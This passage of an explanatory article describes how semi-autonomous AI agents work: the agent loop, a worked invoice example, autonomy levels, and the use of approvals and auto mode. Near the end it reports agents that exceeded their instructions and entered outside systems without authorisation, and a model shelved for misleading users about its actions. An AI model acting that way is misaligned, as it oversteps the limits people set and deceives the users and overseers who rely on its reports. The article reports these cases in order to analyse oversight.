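# Semi-autonomous AI agents and how they differ from artificial general intelligence

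## How a language model becomes a system that acts

A semi-autonomous AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal set by a person. It chooses and carries out the steps itself, but the person still makes some of the decisions. Users ask such agents to fix software bugs, book travel, or find out why a set of accounts does not balance. Most are built around a language model, the same kind of model that answers questions in a chatbot.

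Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a system with roughly the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence, though definitions differ. This is separate from autonomy, which is how far a system operates without its user. A system can be highly autonomous but cope poorly with new situations, or the reverse. People often confuse autonomy with AGI because a program that works for hours without supervision can look like a general mind.

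Agents moved from programmers' tools towards ordinary products during 2026. In *AI in 2026*, a review of the year for the newspaper Business Standard, Shivam gives the example of booking a flight. A chatbot could tell a traveller how to do it, while an agent could search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking once the traveller approves. In September OpenAI said its agents Codex and ChatGPT Work had more than 35 million weekly users, compared with about 5 million for Codex in June, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. The two counts cover different sets of products, so comparing them doesn't give an accurate growth rate.

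### What the model does and what surrounds it

A language model continues text. Given the words "payment is due within thirty", it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, with "days" close to the top. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. Inside the system, each token is a whole number that marks a place in the model's vocabulary, as OpenAI engineer Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of how Codex works. A chatbot produces its answers in the same way. The text so far is a conversation, and the developer has trained the model so that the likely continuation is a useful reply.

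A model's weights, a very large set of numbers inside it, make "days" more likely than "geese". Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A model that processed a firm's bank statement on Monday has the same weights on Tuesday, and they contain nothing from the statement. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, must therefore contain everything specific to the task, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any relevant documents or results. Each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at one time, and the prompt and the reply must both fit within it.

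A model on its own cannot open a file or send a letter. It needs tools, which are software it can call to act or get information, such as a web search or a code runner. It also needs a harness, the program that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls, stores its notes and determines when to stop. The model only produces text. When an agent deletes a file, the model writes a request to delete it and the harness carries out the request. The harness can therefore also block requests, and most safeguards on agents rely on this.

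### The agent loop

The harness starts a run by assembling a prompt. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the prompt begins with the developer's instructions and a list of tools. The harness then adds a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, followed by any instructions the user has left in files, a note of the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

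Each entry in the tool list gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the parameters it accepts. For example, the Codex tool for running commands requires a command, and the model can add a folder and a time limit. Some tools are part of Codex, some come from OpenAI's servers, and users can connect more through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside software.

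The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of text in a fixed format. In Bolin's example the user wants a diagram added to a project's README file, and the model writes a call that names the tool `shell` and gives it the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. Now the model has the contents of the file to go on, and can write the next call accordingly. Reduced to its essentials, the procedure is this:

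```
context = standing instructions + tool list + user's goal
passes = 0
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        stop and show output to the user
    for each tool call in output:
        result = run the call if permitted, otherwise "refused"
        add result to context
    passes = passes + 1
    if passes or cost reach the limit: stop and report the limit
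```

A run normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool, either to give its answer or to ask the user a question. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the manual for the company's agent-building kit, says developers can also limit the number of passes or the amount of spending. Neither limit applies by default. (Anthropic calls a single pass a "turn", whereas Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's request and the closing message, so the two companies' turn counts are not comparable.) A refused tool call does not end the run. The model receives the refusal as if it were a result, and typically tries another way or reports that it could not continue.

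Any planning happens in the text the model writes before and between its tool calls, not in the twelve lines themselves. Codex has a tool called `update_plan` that the model uses to record a list of steps, but this list is also only text in the context, and the model can revise it on any later pass.

The model keeps nothing from one query to the next, so Codex sends the whole conversation each time. If each pass adds *t* tokens, the *n*th query carries *nt* tokens, and the first *n* queries together carry *t*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *tn*(*n* + 1)/2. Eight passes therefore produce a conversation of 8*t* tokens but send 36*t* in total. Bolin acknowledges that the amount sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. However, if a new prompt begins exactly as the previous one did, OpenAI's servers reuse the computation they have already done, and the computation needed to run the model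 grows only in proportion to the conversation's length. Codex therefore adds to the end of the conversation without changing the earlier text. If the user changes folder partway through, for example, the harness appends a note about the change and does not edit the old one. An early version listed some of the tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented the servers from reusing earlier computation.

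### One run in full

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at a small design studio asks an agent in early May why the March invoices do not match the bank statement. The harness gives the agent tools for listing invoices, reading the bank statement, looking up a single bank entry, running code and searching the studio's mail. None of these tools can change anything.

| Pass | Tool call | Result that the harness adds to the context |
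| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `list_invoices(month="2026-03")` | 14 invoices, numbered 1038 to 1051, total €48,200 |
| 2 | `read_bank(from="2026-03-01", to="2026-03-31")` | 13 payments from customers, total €46,055 |
| 3 | `read_bank(from="2026-04-01", to="2026-04-30")` | 11 payments from customers, all for invoices numbered 1052 or higher |
| 4 | `run_code(...)`, with a short script that pairs invoices and payments by customer and amount | 12 exact pairs. Left over: invoice 1043 (Lindqvist, €3,900), invoice 1051 (Harbour Café, €2,100) and a payment of €3,855 from Lindqvist |
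| 5 | `read_entry(date="2026-03-18", customer="Lindqvist")` | Sent €3,900, bank charge €45, received €3,855 |
| 6 | `list_invoices(customer="Harbour Café")` | Invoice 1038, 2 March, €2,100, menu design; invoice 1051, 27 March, €2,100, menu design |
| 7 | `search_mail(query="Harbour Café invoice")` | Message of 30 March: the café has paid for its menu and has now received a second bill for it |
| 8 | none | The model writes its answer, and the run ends |

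After the second pass the gap is €2,145. The model writes that a customer billed late in March paid in April, and that the invoice is probably 1051 of 27 March. The guess is sensible but wrong, because the April statement contains no payment for any March invoice. Once this result is in the context, the model is continuing a text that includes a failed explanation, which makes a different kind of step likely. It stops looking for a late payment and has a script compare the two lists line by line, although no programmer wrote a rule to match by amount if April is empty.

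The comparison shows that the €2,145 gap has two unrelated causes. A bank kept €45 of Lindqvist's transfer, and the studio seems to have billed the café twice for €2,100. The café may well have ordered two menus at the same price, though, so a run that stopped after the sixth pass would have reported a guess as a finding. The mail confirms the double billing. In its answer, the agent explains both causes and proposes that the bookkeeper cancel invoice 1051 and record the €45 as a bank charge. She has to do both herself because the harness gave the agent no tool for changing the books.

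Anthropic describes a similar run in programming. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one, reruns the tests, sees all three pass and writes a closing message. In both runs, the environment supplies facts that the model could not have produced from its weights, such as whether a test passes or whether the sums account for the whole gap. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024, treats such checks as crucial at every step. The check is weaker in the invoice case, because arithmetic confirms that the amounts add up but only a message from a customer confirms what they mean.

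### Chatbot, workflow and agent

A chatbot without tools would answer the same question by naming common causes, such as late payments, bank charges, part payments and duplicate invoices. Its answer would include both of the true causes, but the bookkeeper would still have to do all the checking. She could instead paste in both lists and ask for a comparison, but then she would be doing by hand what the harness does.

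A programmer could also fix the steps in advance. The code would fetch the month's invoices and payments, pair them, and pass whatever is left over to a language model with the instruction to write a short report. Schluntz and Zhang call such a system a workflow, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths. In an agent, by their definition, the model directs the process and its own use of tools. The workflow would reach the three leftover items faster than the agent did, without the detour through April, and would then stop. A programmer who knew the trade might add steps for bank charges and duplicate invoices, but a step that goes through the customer's mail is much less likely to occur to anyone in advance.

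For a firm that reconciles its accounts every month, a workflow may well be a better choice than an agent. Anthropic, even though it sells agents, advises developers to use the simplest design that works, and for many applications a single query with the right documents in the prompt is enough. Workflows suit well-defined tasks because they are predictable, while agents suit problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. Agents also cost more and take longer to answer, and one error can lead to another.

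The line between the two designs is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because systems vary in how many choices the programmer leaves to the model. Some of Anthropic's workflow patterns are fixed, such as a chain in which each query works on the output of the one before, or a vote among several attempts at the same task. In another pattern, "orchestrator-workers", the code path is also fixed, but a central model decides how to split the task into parts and hands them to other models.

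Older definitions of an agent are much wider. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, according to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). By that definition, a thermostat is an agent. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's 1995 survey, *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, gives a stricter definition, in which an agent operates without direct intervention by people, communicates with other agents, responds to changes in its environment, and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. The invoice agent largely meets these criteria, although it takes the initiative only after somebody has asked it a question. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* itself defines an agent as compound software that includes at least one AI model and takes actions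 within an environment, which would also include many workflows. Simon Willison, in a blog note also titled *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word assume that everyone shares their definition. Here, an agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions in an environment through tools and uses the results to choose its next action. This definition excludes the thermostat, because it has no AI model, and the reconciliation workflow, because its next step is the same whatever the last result was.

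### Subagents and scheduled runs

The products of 2026 still use this loop, but one agent can also start others, and a run can begin without anyone typing a request.

A subagent is an agent that another agent gives part of its task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, each subagent has its own context window, instructions, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary to the main agent, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The main purpose is to save space in the main agent's context window. Long sessions fill up with abandoned ideas and files that mattered for only one step, and OpenAI's *Subagents*, the corresponding page for Codex, warns that a session can become less reliable as this material builds up. If the bookkeeper asks about the whole year, a single agent would have to hold twelve months of invoices, statements and mail in one window. Twelve subagents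 could work in parallel, each reading one month's records and sending back a paragraph.

Subagents use more tokens than a single agent would, since each runs the model and its tools separately. OpenAI also recommends them mainly for reading tasks, because agents that edit the same code at once can interfere with each other. A less visible problem is that their summaries can omit details that matter. If each of the twelve subagents finds a shortfall of €45 and leaves it out as too small to mention, the main agent cannot tell that the same charge recurs every month.

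Willison wrote in March 2026 that coding agents widely supported delegating work to subagents. Products differ in whether the user or the agent initiates this. Claude Code delegates automatically when a task fits the description of an available subagent. According to the OpenAI page, Codex starts subagents only when the user asks for them, but a later edition of OpenAI's documentation adds a setting called Ultra, in which ChatGPT may delegate without being asked.

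A scheduled run is an ordinary run with a stored prompt. Anthropic lets users save a prompt with the code and outside services it needs, then start it on a schedule, by a signal from another program, or by an event such as a proposed change to a project's code. The run takes place on Anthropic's computers, so the user's laptop can be shut. In one suggested use, a monitoring program starts a run when it detects too many errors, and the agent looks for the recent change that caused them and drafts a repair for the engineer on duty. Codex has a similar feature. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026) gives a weekly review and a morning briefing as examples, with the results left for the user to look over.

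There may be nobody watching when an agent runs from a stored prompt, so the prompt has to describe what a successful result looks like. The prompt counts as an assignment, but under Anthropic's rules it cannot count as the user's consent to an action during the run, because it proves only that an authorised session on the user's account stored the text earlier.

Later in the year, companies extended the idea to agents that are always on. OpenAI presented its Dots in September. Business Standard reports that they run on their own cloud computers, follow a user's projects across applications, and need explicit consent for actions such as changing a password or permanently deleting data. Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Duet would suit the bookkeeper, as one of its advertised uses is checking payment and accounting services for unpaid invoices without waiting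 for a prompt. International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* adds that Duet asks before it sends messages or makes payments, and that only the user can mark a task as complete. These descriptions come from the products' makers, though CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Anthropic admits Duet can misjudge what is urgent and is still less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets.

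### Where the loop breaks

The companies' manuals describe several ways the loop fails but do not give a rate for each, so it is hard to tell which failures cause users the most trouble.

The simplest failure is a call that the tool cannot run. A model may leave out a required parameter, or write "March" where the tool accepts only "2026-03". Some formats make mistakes more likely. For example, the usual notation for writing out only the changes to a file requires the model to state how many lines will change before it has written any of them. When Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, a test made of real programming problems, the model kept giving file locations relative to the current folder, which caused errors after it moved to a different one. The developers changed the tool to accept only full locations, and the errors stopped. They spent more time on the tools than on the main prompt.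 Malformed calls are easy to spot because the tool returns an error message, which goes into the context so that the model can correct itself on the next pass. A well-formed call with the wrong content is harder to spot because it produces no error message. If the user wants invoices from March 2026, `list_invoices(month="2025-03")` still runs, but it returns invoices from 2025.

Misread results do more harm because nothing flags them. In the invoice run, the model's change of explanation on the third pass was justified only if the April statement was complete. If the bank tool had returned only the first page, the late payment might have been on the second, and the model would have dropped a correct explanation. Similarly, a search that returns nothing because the connection failed can look much like one that returns nothing because there is nothing to find. Nothing in the loop itself catches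 such errors. It ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call, even if that reply wrongly claims success. Anthropic warns users of scheduled runs that the label "Succeeded" means that the session ended without a reported failure, and that they have to open the transcript to find out whether the agent did the work. The closing message can also be misleading for reasons other than a misread result. In September OpenAI shelved a stronger version of its Astra model because, according to the company's explanation reported in Business Standard, the model had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions.

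Agents also repeat themselves. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent stuck in an endless search for papers, and say the user should be able to take over in such a case. After a failed call, the context is nearly the same as before, with one unhelpful result added at the end, and a model tends to continue nearly the same text in nearly the same way. Repeated calls waste money even when the tool only reads data, and if the tool sends payment reminders, a customer may get five of them. A limit on the number of passes ends such a run, but it also ends good runs that need more time. A limit of three would have stopped the invoice agent just after its first guess failed, before it had produced a result.

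Last, the context window fills up as instructions, tool descriptions, calls and results accumulate. One large file can take up thousands of tokens. Harnesses therefore replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction, but Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the run may be lost. If the bookkeeper wrote at the start that the agent must not contact Harbour Café, and the summary leaves that out, the model no longer has the instruction. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness puts back into the prompt with every query.

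## What makes an agent semi-autonomous: which decisions stay with a person

The invoice agent could only read the studio's records, so the bookkeeper had to cancel the duplicate invoice herself. Suppose the studio adds tools that cancel invoices, record bank charges and send mail. The model and the goal stay the same, but someone must decide whether the agent may use the new tools without asking, must get permission first, or may only suggest actions to the bookkeeper. The agent is semi-autonomous if it works out the steps and she keeps some of the decisions about using the tools.

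### Autonomy, agency and capability

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, so an agent does not need a mind to have agency. A software agent's agency depends largely on its tools. Capability is how well the agent performs, which developers usually measure with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

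One example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It cannot browse the web, so it has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background of an application and works through large numbers of sums unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Capability can vary separately from both, since the calculator agent may get every sum right or many of them wrong with the same tool and the same lack of supervision.

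Giving the studio's agent a tool for cancelling invoices increases its agency. Letting it cancel them without asking increases its autonomy, and replacing its model with a better one increases its capability. A manager who worries about wrong cancellations can withhold the tool or require approval, and either measure leaves the decision with the bookkeeper. Withholding the tool means she has to do every cancellation by hand, but it is safer, because an agent that has the tool can still cancel the wrong invoice if she approves it carelessly.

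### Five levels, from operator to observer

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They take one research agent through all five, with the same model, tools and request each time. The invoice task, with the new tools added, works out like this:

| Level and user's role | What happens | How the bookkeeper keeps control |
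| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | She plans the work and compares the lists herself. When she opens the bank statement, the agent offers to add up the payments. | The agent acts only when she asks it to or accepts its offer. |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She takes the questions about customers, because she knows them, and the agent pairs invoices with payments. | She can edit the agent's work and take over any step. |
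| 3. Consultant | The agent does the whole investigation. On the way it asks her whether Harbour Café might have ordered two menus, and how she prefers to correct a duplicate invoice. | She can pause the agent and ask for changes by message. |
| 4. Approver | The agent investigates without consulting her, chooses to cancel invoice 1051 and stops for her confirmation. It would also stop if the bank asked for a password. | She approves or refuses consequential actions, and helps when the agent is stuck. |
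| 5. Observer | The agent cancels the invoice, records the €45 charge, writes to the café and reports that the books balance. | She can read the activity log and switch the agent off. |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, since in both the agent does the work and sometimes turns to the user. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who contributes knowledge that shapes the work, while at level 4 the user is an approver, who accepts or rejects a choice the agent has already made. In the original example, the level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, while the level 4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation. An agent that asks whether the café might have ordered two menus may learn a fact that no document contains, but a user who is asked to confirm the cancellation of invoice 1051 is more likely to click through quickly.

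Levels 2 to 4 count as semi-autonomous. At level 1 the person chooses the steps, so the agent is only an assistant. At level 5 the person sets the goal and afterwards decides only whether to switch the agent off. Level 2 is borderline because the agent chooses steps only for its own share of the task. Feng and colleagues use "semi-autonomously" in passing to describe a capable agent that gathers feedback at regular intervals. That description fits levels 2 and 3 best, but a level 4 agent that must wait for approval also leaves a decision to a person.

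The right level depends on the task and on the agent's agency, so a higher level isn't always better. Level 1 suits work where a mistake would be serious and the user is an expert, and level 2 also keeps the user practising the skill. Level 4 suits jobs with many minor decisions. If its agent had read-only tools, the studio could run it at level 5 without any risk to the books, though the agent might still give a wrong answer. A single product can also work at several levels at once. Anthropic's Duet, for example, searches unprompted but needs approval to pay.

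### Finding an agent's level by helping it

Most benchmarks measure how often an agent succeeds alone, not how much help it would need to succeed more often. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find the least help an agent needs to reach a set threshold, such as a share of tasks completed. A person or a second AI system acts as the helper. In the first round the agent gets no help, and if it reaches the threshold it is at level 5. If it falls short, the helper approves or refuses its actions in the next round, as a level 4 user would. The helper becomes more involved with each further round until the agent passes, and the tester works out the agent's level from a record of the help.

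Suppose the studio tests its agent on 50 old reconciliations and sets the threshold *T* at 90%. The agent solves 31 alone (62%), 34 with approvals and passwords (68%), and 46 when the bookkeeper also answers its questions and comments on its plans (92%). Only the last result passes the threshold, so the agent is at level 3. Finding that an agent belongs at level 1 takes five rounds, so the authors suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down. They propose this method but report no trial results.

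The test does not quite fit Feng and colleagues' own definition of autonomy, which is based on how a developer designs the agent. With the same design, a better model might solve 46 of the 50 cases alone and move the agent from level 3 to level 5. The test therefore measures the highest level at which the agent performs well enough, which depends on capability. Feng and colleagues also want an outside body to issue "autonomy certificates" stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate. The test is not enough for this purpose, because an agent that succeeds only with a consultant's help will not necessarily wait for the consultant before it acts.

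### Older scales

Engineers ranked machines by their independence long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) sets out a ten-step scale, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell anyone. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) traces such scales back to factory automation in the 1950s. It also describes a scheme by Parasuraman and colleagues (2000) that rates four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. ALFUS, a framework for the US standards institute NIST (2005), has three dimensions: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from a human operator.

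Porter and colleagues argue that a single autonomy level leaves out too much. Level 3 on a scale for cars means that a human is ready to take over, while on one for ships it means that nobody is. A low level can also make a system look safe even when its surroundings are unpredictable. Their own scheme has eight ratings, including separate ones for independence from intervention and independence from oversight, which Feng and colleagues treat as one. A system may rarely need help but still require frequent monitoring, for example for legal reasons. An invoice agent could run for a month without asking a question while the bookkeeper read its log every evening.

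### Permissions, approvals, interruptions and questions

Permissions are rules set before the run that specify, for example, which tools the agent may call and which folders it may change. The harness applies them to each tool call, so they can hold even when the model misinterprets its instructions. A stricter version is a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent's tools cannot reach anything dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Whoever sets the rules also has to anticipate the cases they will cover. If the studio permits the agent to cancel invoices, the agent can also cancel the wrong one.

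With approval, a person decides each case individually. The harness holds back the call, shows it to the user and waits. When the bookkeeper sees `cancel_invoice(number=1051)`, she can use what she knows about the café to decide whether to allow it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). But somebody has to be there to respond, so a job that could run through lunch stops at the first request.

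With interruption, the agent acts without waiting for approval, and the user steps in when something looks wrong. This causes no delay when there are no problems, but it works only if the user notices one early enough, and it cannot recall a message the agent has already sent.

The agent can also choose to ask the user a question and wait for the answer. This can involve the user when her knowledge is most useful, but the model must recognise that it is unsure. If it wrongly assumes the April statement is complete, it has no reason to ask about a second page.

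### How people use these controls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from Claude Code and from the company's public API, the interface through which other firms' software uses its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, and some of its analyses cover 500,000 sessions. It cannot link separate API requests into a session, so it sampled 998,481 tool calls and examined each one individually. Claude did much of the classifying, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules.

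To measure how long the agent works alone, the researchers timed each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this fall was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people came back from the holidays with more narrowly defined work. Nearly every percentile below the 99th hardly changed, so the growth was confined to a very small part of usage. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model may do the same work in less time.

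Experienced users gave Claude more freedom to act. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking each action and start watching the work as a whole. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. The company concedes that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, which could help explain the rise in automatic approval.

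Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or to get approval or confirmation (11%). People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The counts suggest that Claude recognizes difficulty to some extent, but Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

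Claude found signs of human involvement in 73% of tool calls on Anthropic's API and classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, and Anthropic treats it as an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes wrongly detected involvement, for instance when the agent was only analysing a message that a person had written. However, some customers may review the results later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Claude found involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The sample counts individual calls, so an agent that makes hundreds of small code edits counts for far more than one that sends a single important letter. Almost half of the sample was software engineering.

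Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This fits the idea of a semi-autonomous agent fairly well, although Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, so it also partly decided what the task was.

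A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions. The average rose to about 16 actions per prompt when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, and fell to about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. The agent also did more independent work for users who knew the subject well, with about 12 actions per prompt in typical expert sessions and about five in typical novice ones. This is presumably because an expert can state in one message what a novice has to discover over several.

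The shares count every decision equally, though one decision about who may see customers' data can matter more than 20 decisions about which file to use. They also depend on how a model interpreted the transcripts, and they exclude runs in which no person takes part, which Anthropic says make up a substantial part of activity.

### Approval without reading

Requiring a person's approval leaves a decision with them only if they actually make it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that they approve without thinking, because most requests are probably harmless. But users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they consider what the agent intends to do and then approve the individual commands with little scrutiny.

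Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, which suggests fatigue more than ignorance. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed, so human review added almost nothing.

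The testers were not working on their own projects, so the experiment may understate how carefully people read when their own work is at risk. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users had chosen their own settings and may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that stop less often get more work done. Still, the results are consistent, and the testers' lack of involvement alone cannot explain a gap as large as the experiment's.

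On 14 August Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The February figures on auto-approval predate the change in default.

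Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Kai, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, divides his work this way. He uses auto mode for all his own code, often in three or four sessions at once, but reviews each item when Claude comments on other teams' work.

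The results suggest that the studio should ask the bookkeeper for approval rarely and make each request worth reading. She is more likely to notice a mistake in a one-page plan for correcting the March accounts than in the fortieth request to open a file.

### Whether autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and their five versions of one agent show that this choice exists. For example, the August change to Claude Code made new sessions more autonomous overnight, with the same models available. The opposing view is that capability drives autonomy, because people don't want to supervise an agent that no longer needs it and can't sensibly leave an unreliable one alone.

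Anthropic's February study offers some evidence on each side. The longest turns grew smoothly across new model releases. Anthropic argues that they would have jumped at each release if capability were the only cause. This argument is weakened by the fact that users may need weeks to find out what a new model can handle, which would smooth out the jumps. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That fits the capability view, although the staff and the product also had four months to improve. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites tests by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete, but admits that these cannot be compared directly with turn length.

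Most likely, an agent's capability limits which levels of autonomy are useful, and the developer chooses among them under commercial pressure. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. A firm can still insist on approving everything, but it gives up some of that output. Anthropic describes autonomy as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product.

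Limits on an agent's autonomy also work only if the agent keeps to them. In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which agents went beyond their instructions and entered outside systems without authorisation. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* reports that agents built on OpenAI's models accessed sites including US federal portals and an Australian health database. In terms of the five levels, the agents in these cases took decisions reserved for people, although no developer had moved them to a higher level. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers.

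OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because of this and the misleading reports to users mentioned earlier. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it described its work to the user. Each fault makes the other worse, because a user who relies on the agent's report may not learn that it exceeded its limits.

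OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. In Feng and colleagues' terms, this reduces the models' agency, so safety during training depends less on whether they stay within a limit. This remedy is hard to apply to customers' agents, since one that books flights needs internet access. OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 follows users' directions more closely when producing documents and spreadsheets, but this does not show that an agent will stay out of systems it has no permission to enter.

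### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as they hand more control to AI agents. They reviewed research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports to assess how greater autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, safety and privacy. Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy. For example, a language model that only answers questions can give the user a false answer that looks correct. A model that chooses tools may also choose the wrong one, and over many steps one error can lead to others. Misplaced trust adds to the harm, because people give private information to systems that a malicious third party can hijack. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, which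 retain some human control.

Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion applies to fewer systems than their title suggests. By "fully autonomous" they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because such a system might be able to override human control. Their scale is based on what the model controls in the program, whereas Feng and colleagues' scale is based on the user's role. The calculator agent is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale if its user can only watch it, but it is far below the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it can't create new code. The invoice agent, however, wrote and ran a short script on its fourth pass. Mitchell and colleagues' summary table describes the top level only as a model that creates and executes new code, which would include the invoice agent and nearly every coding agent now in use. The words "beyond predefined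 constraints" are therefore essential, because they exclude a sandboxed script that can only read two lists.

The claim that risk rises with each bit of control a person gives up is harder to defend. It rests on a survey of possible harms, without measurements of how often they occur. If the results of the tester experiment hold more widely, replacing a tired person's approval with an automated check lowers the risk even though it gives up control. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that the tired person had very little control left to give up, and they say that the merits of a semi-autonomous system depend on how people are involved. The incidents of 2026 support their main worry, since agents with wide powers exceeded their limits. The incidents also count against relying on the label "semi-autonomous", because people had set those limits.

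Feng and colleagues are nearly as cautious about level 5, writing that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions in tasks where a user's intervention demonstrably makes the result worse, and in closed environments that keep any damage away from the user's own environment. A copy of the studio's books would be a closed environment of this kind. The agent could cancel anything in the copy, and the bookkeeper could then decide which changes to make in the original.

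## How prompting elicits multi-step behaviour

In the invoice run, the model checked the April statement because it had just written that a customer had probably paid late. Much of an agent's work depends on such written steps, and researchers first got models to produce them by changing only the prompt. They ran the main experiments in 2022 and 2023 on models now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the reason the methods worked still applies to current agents.

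### Why written steps help

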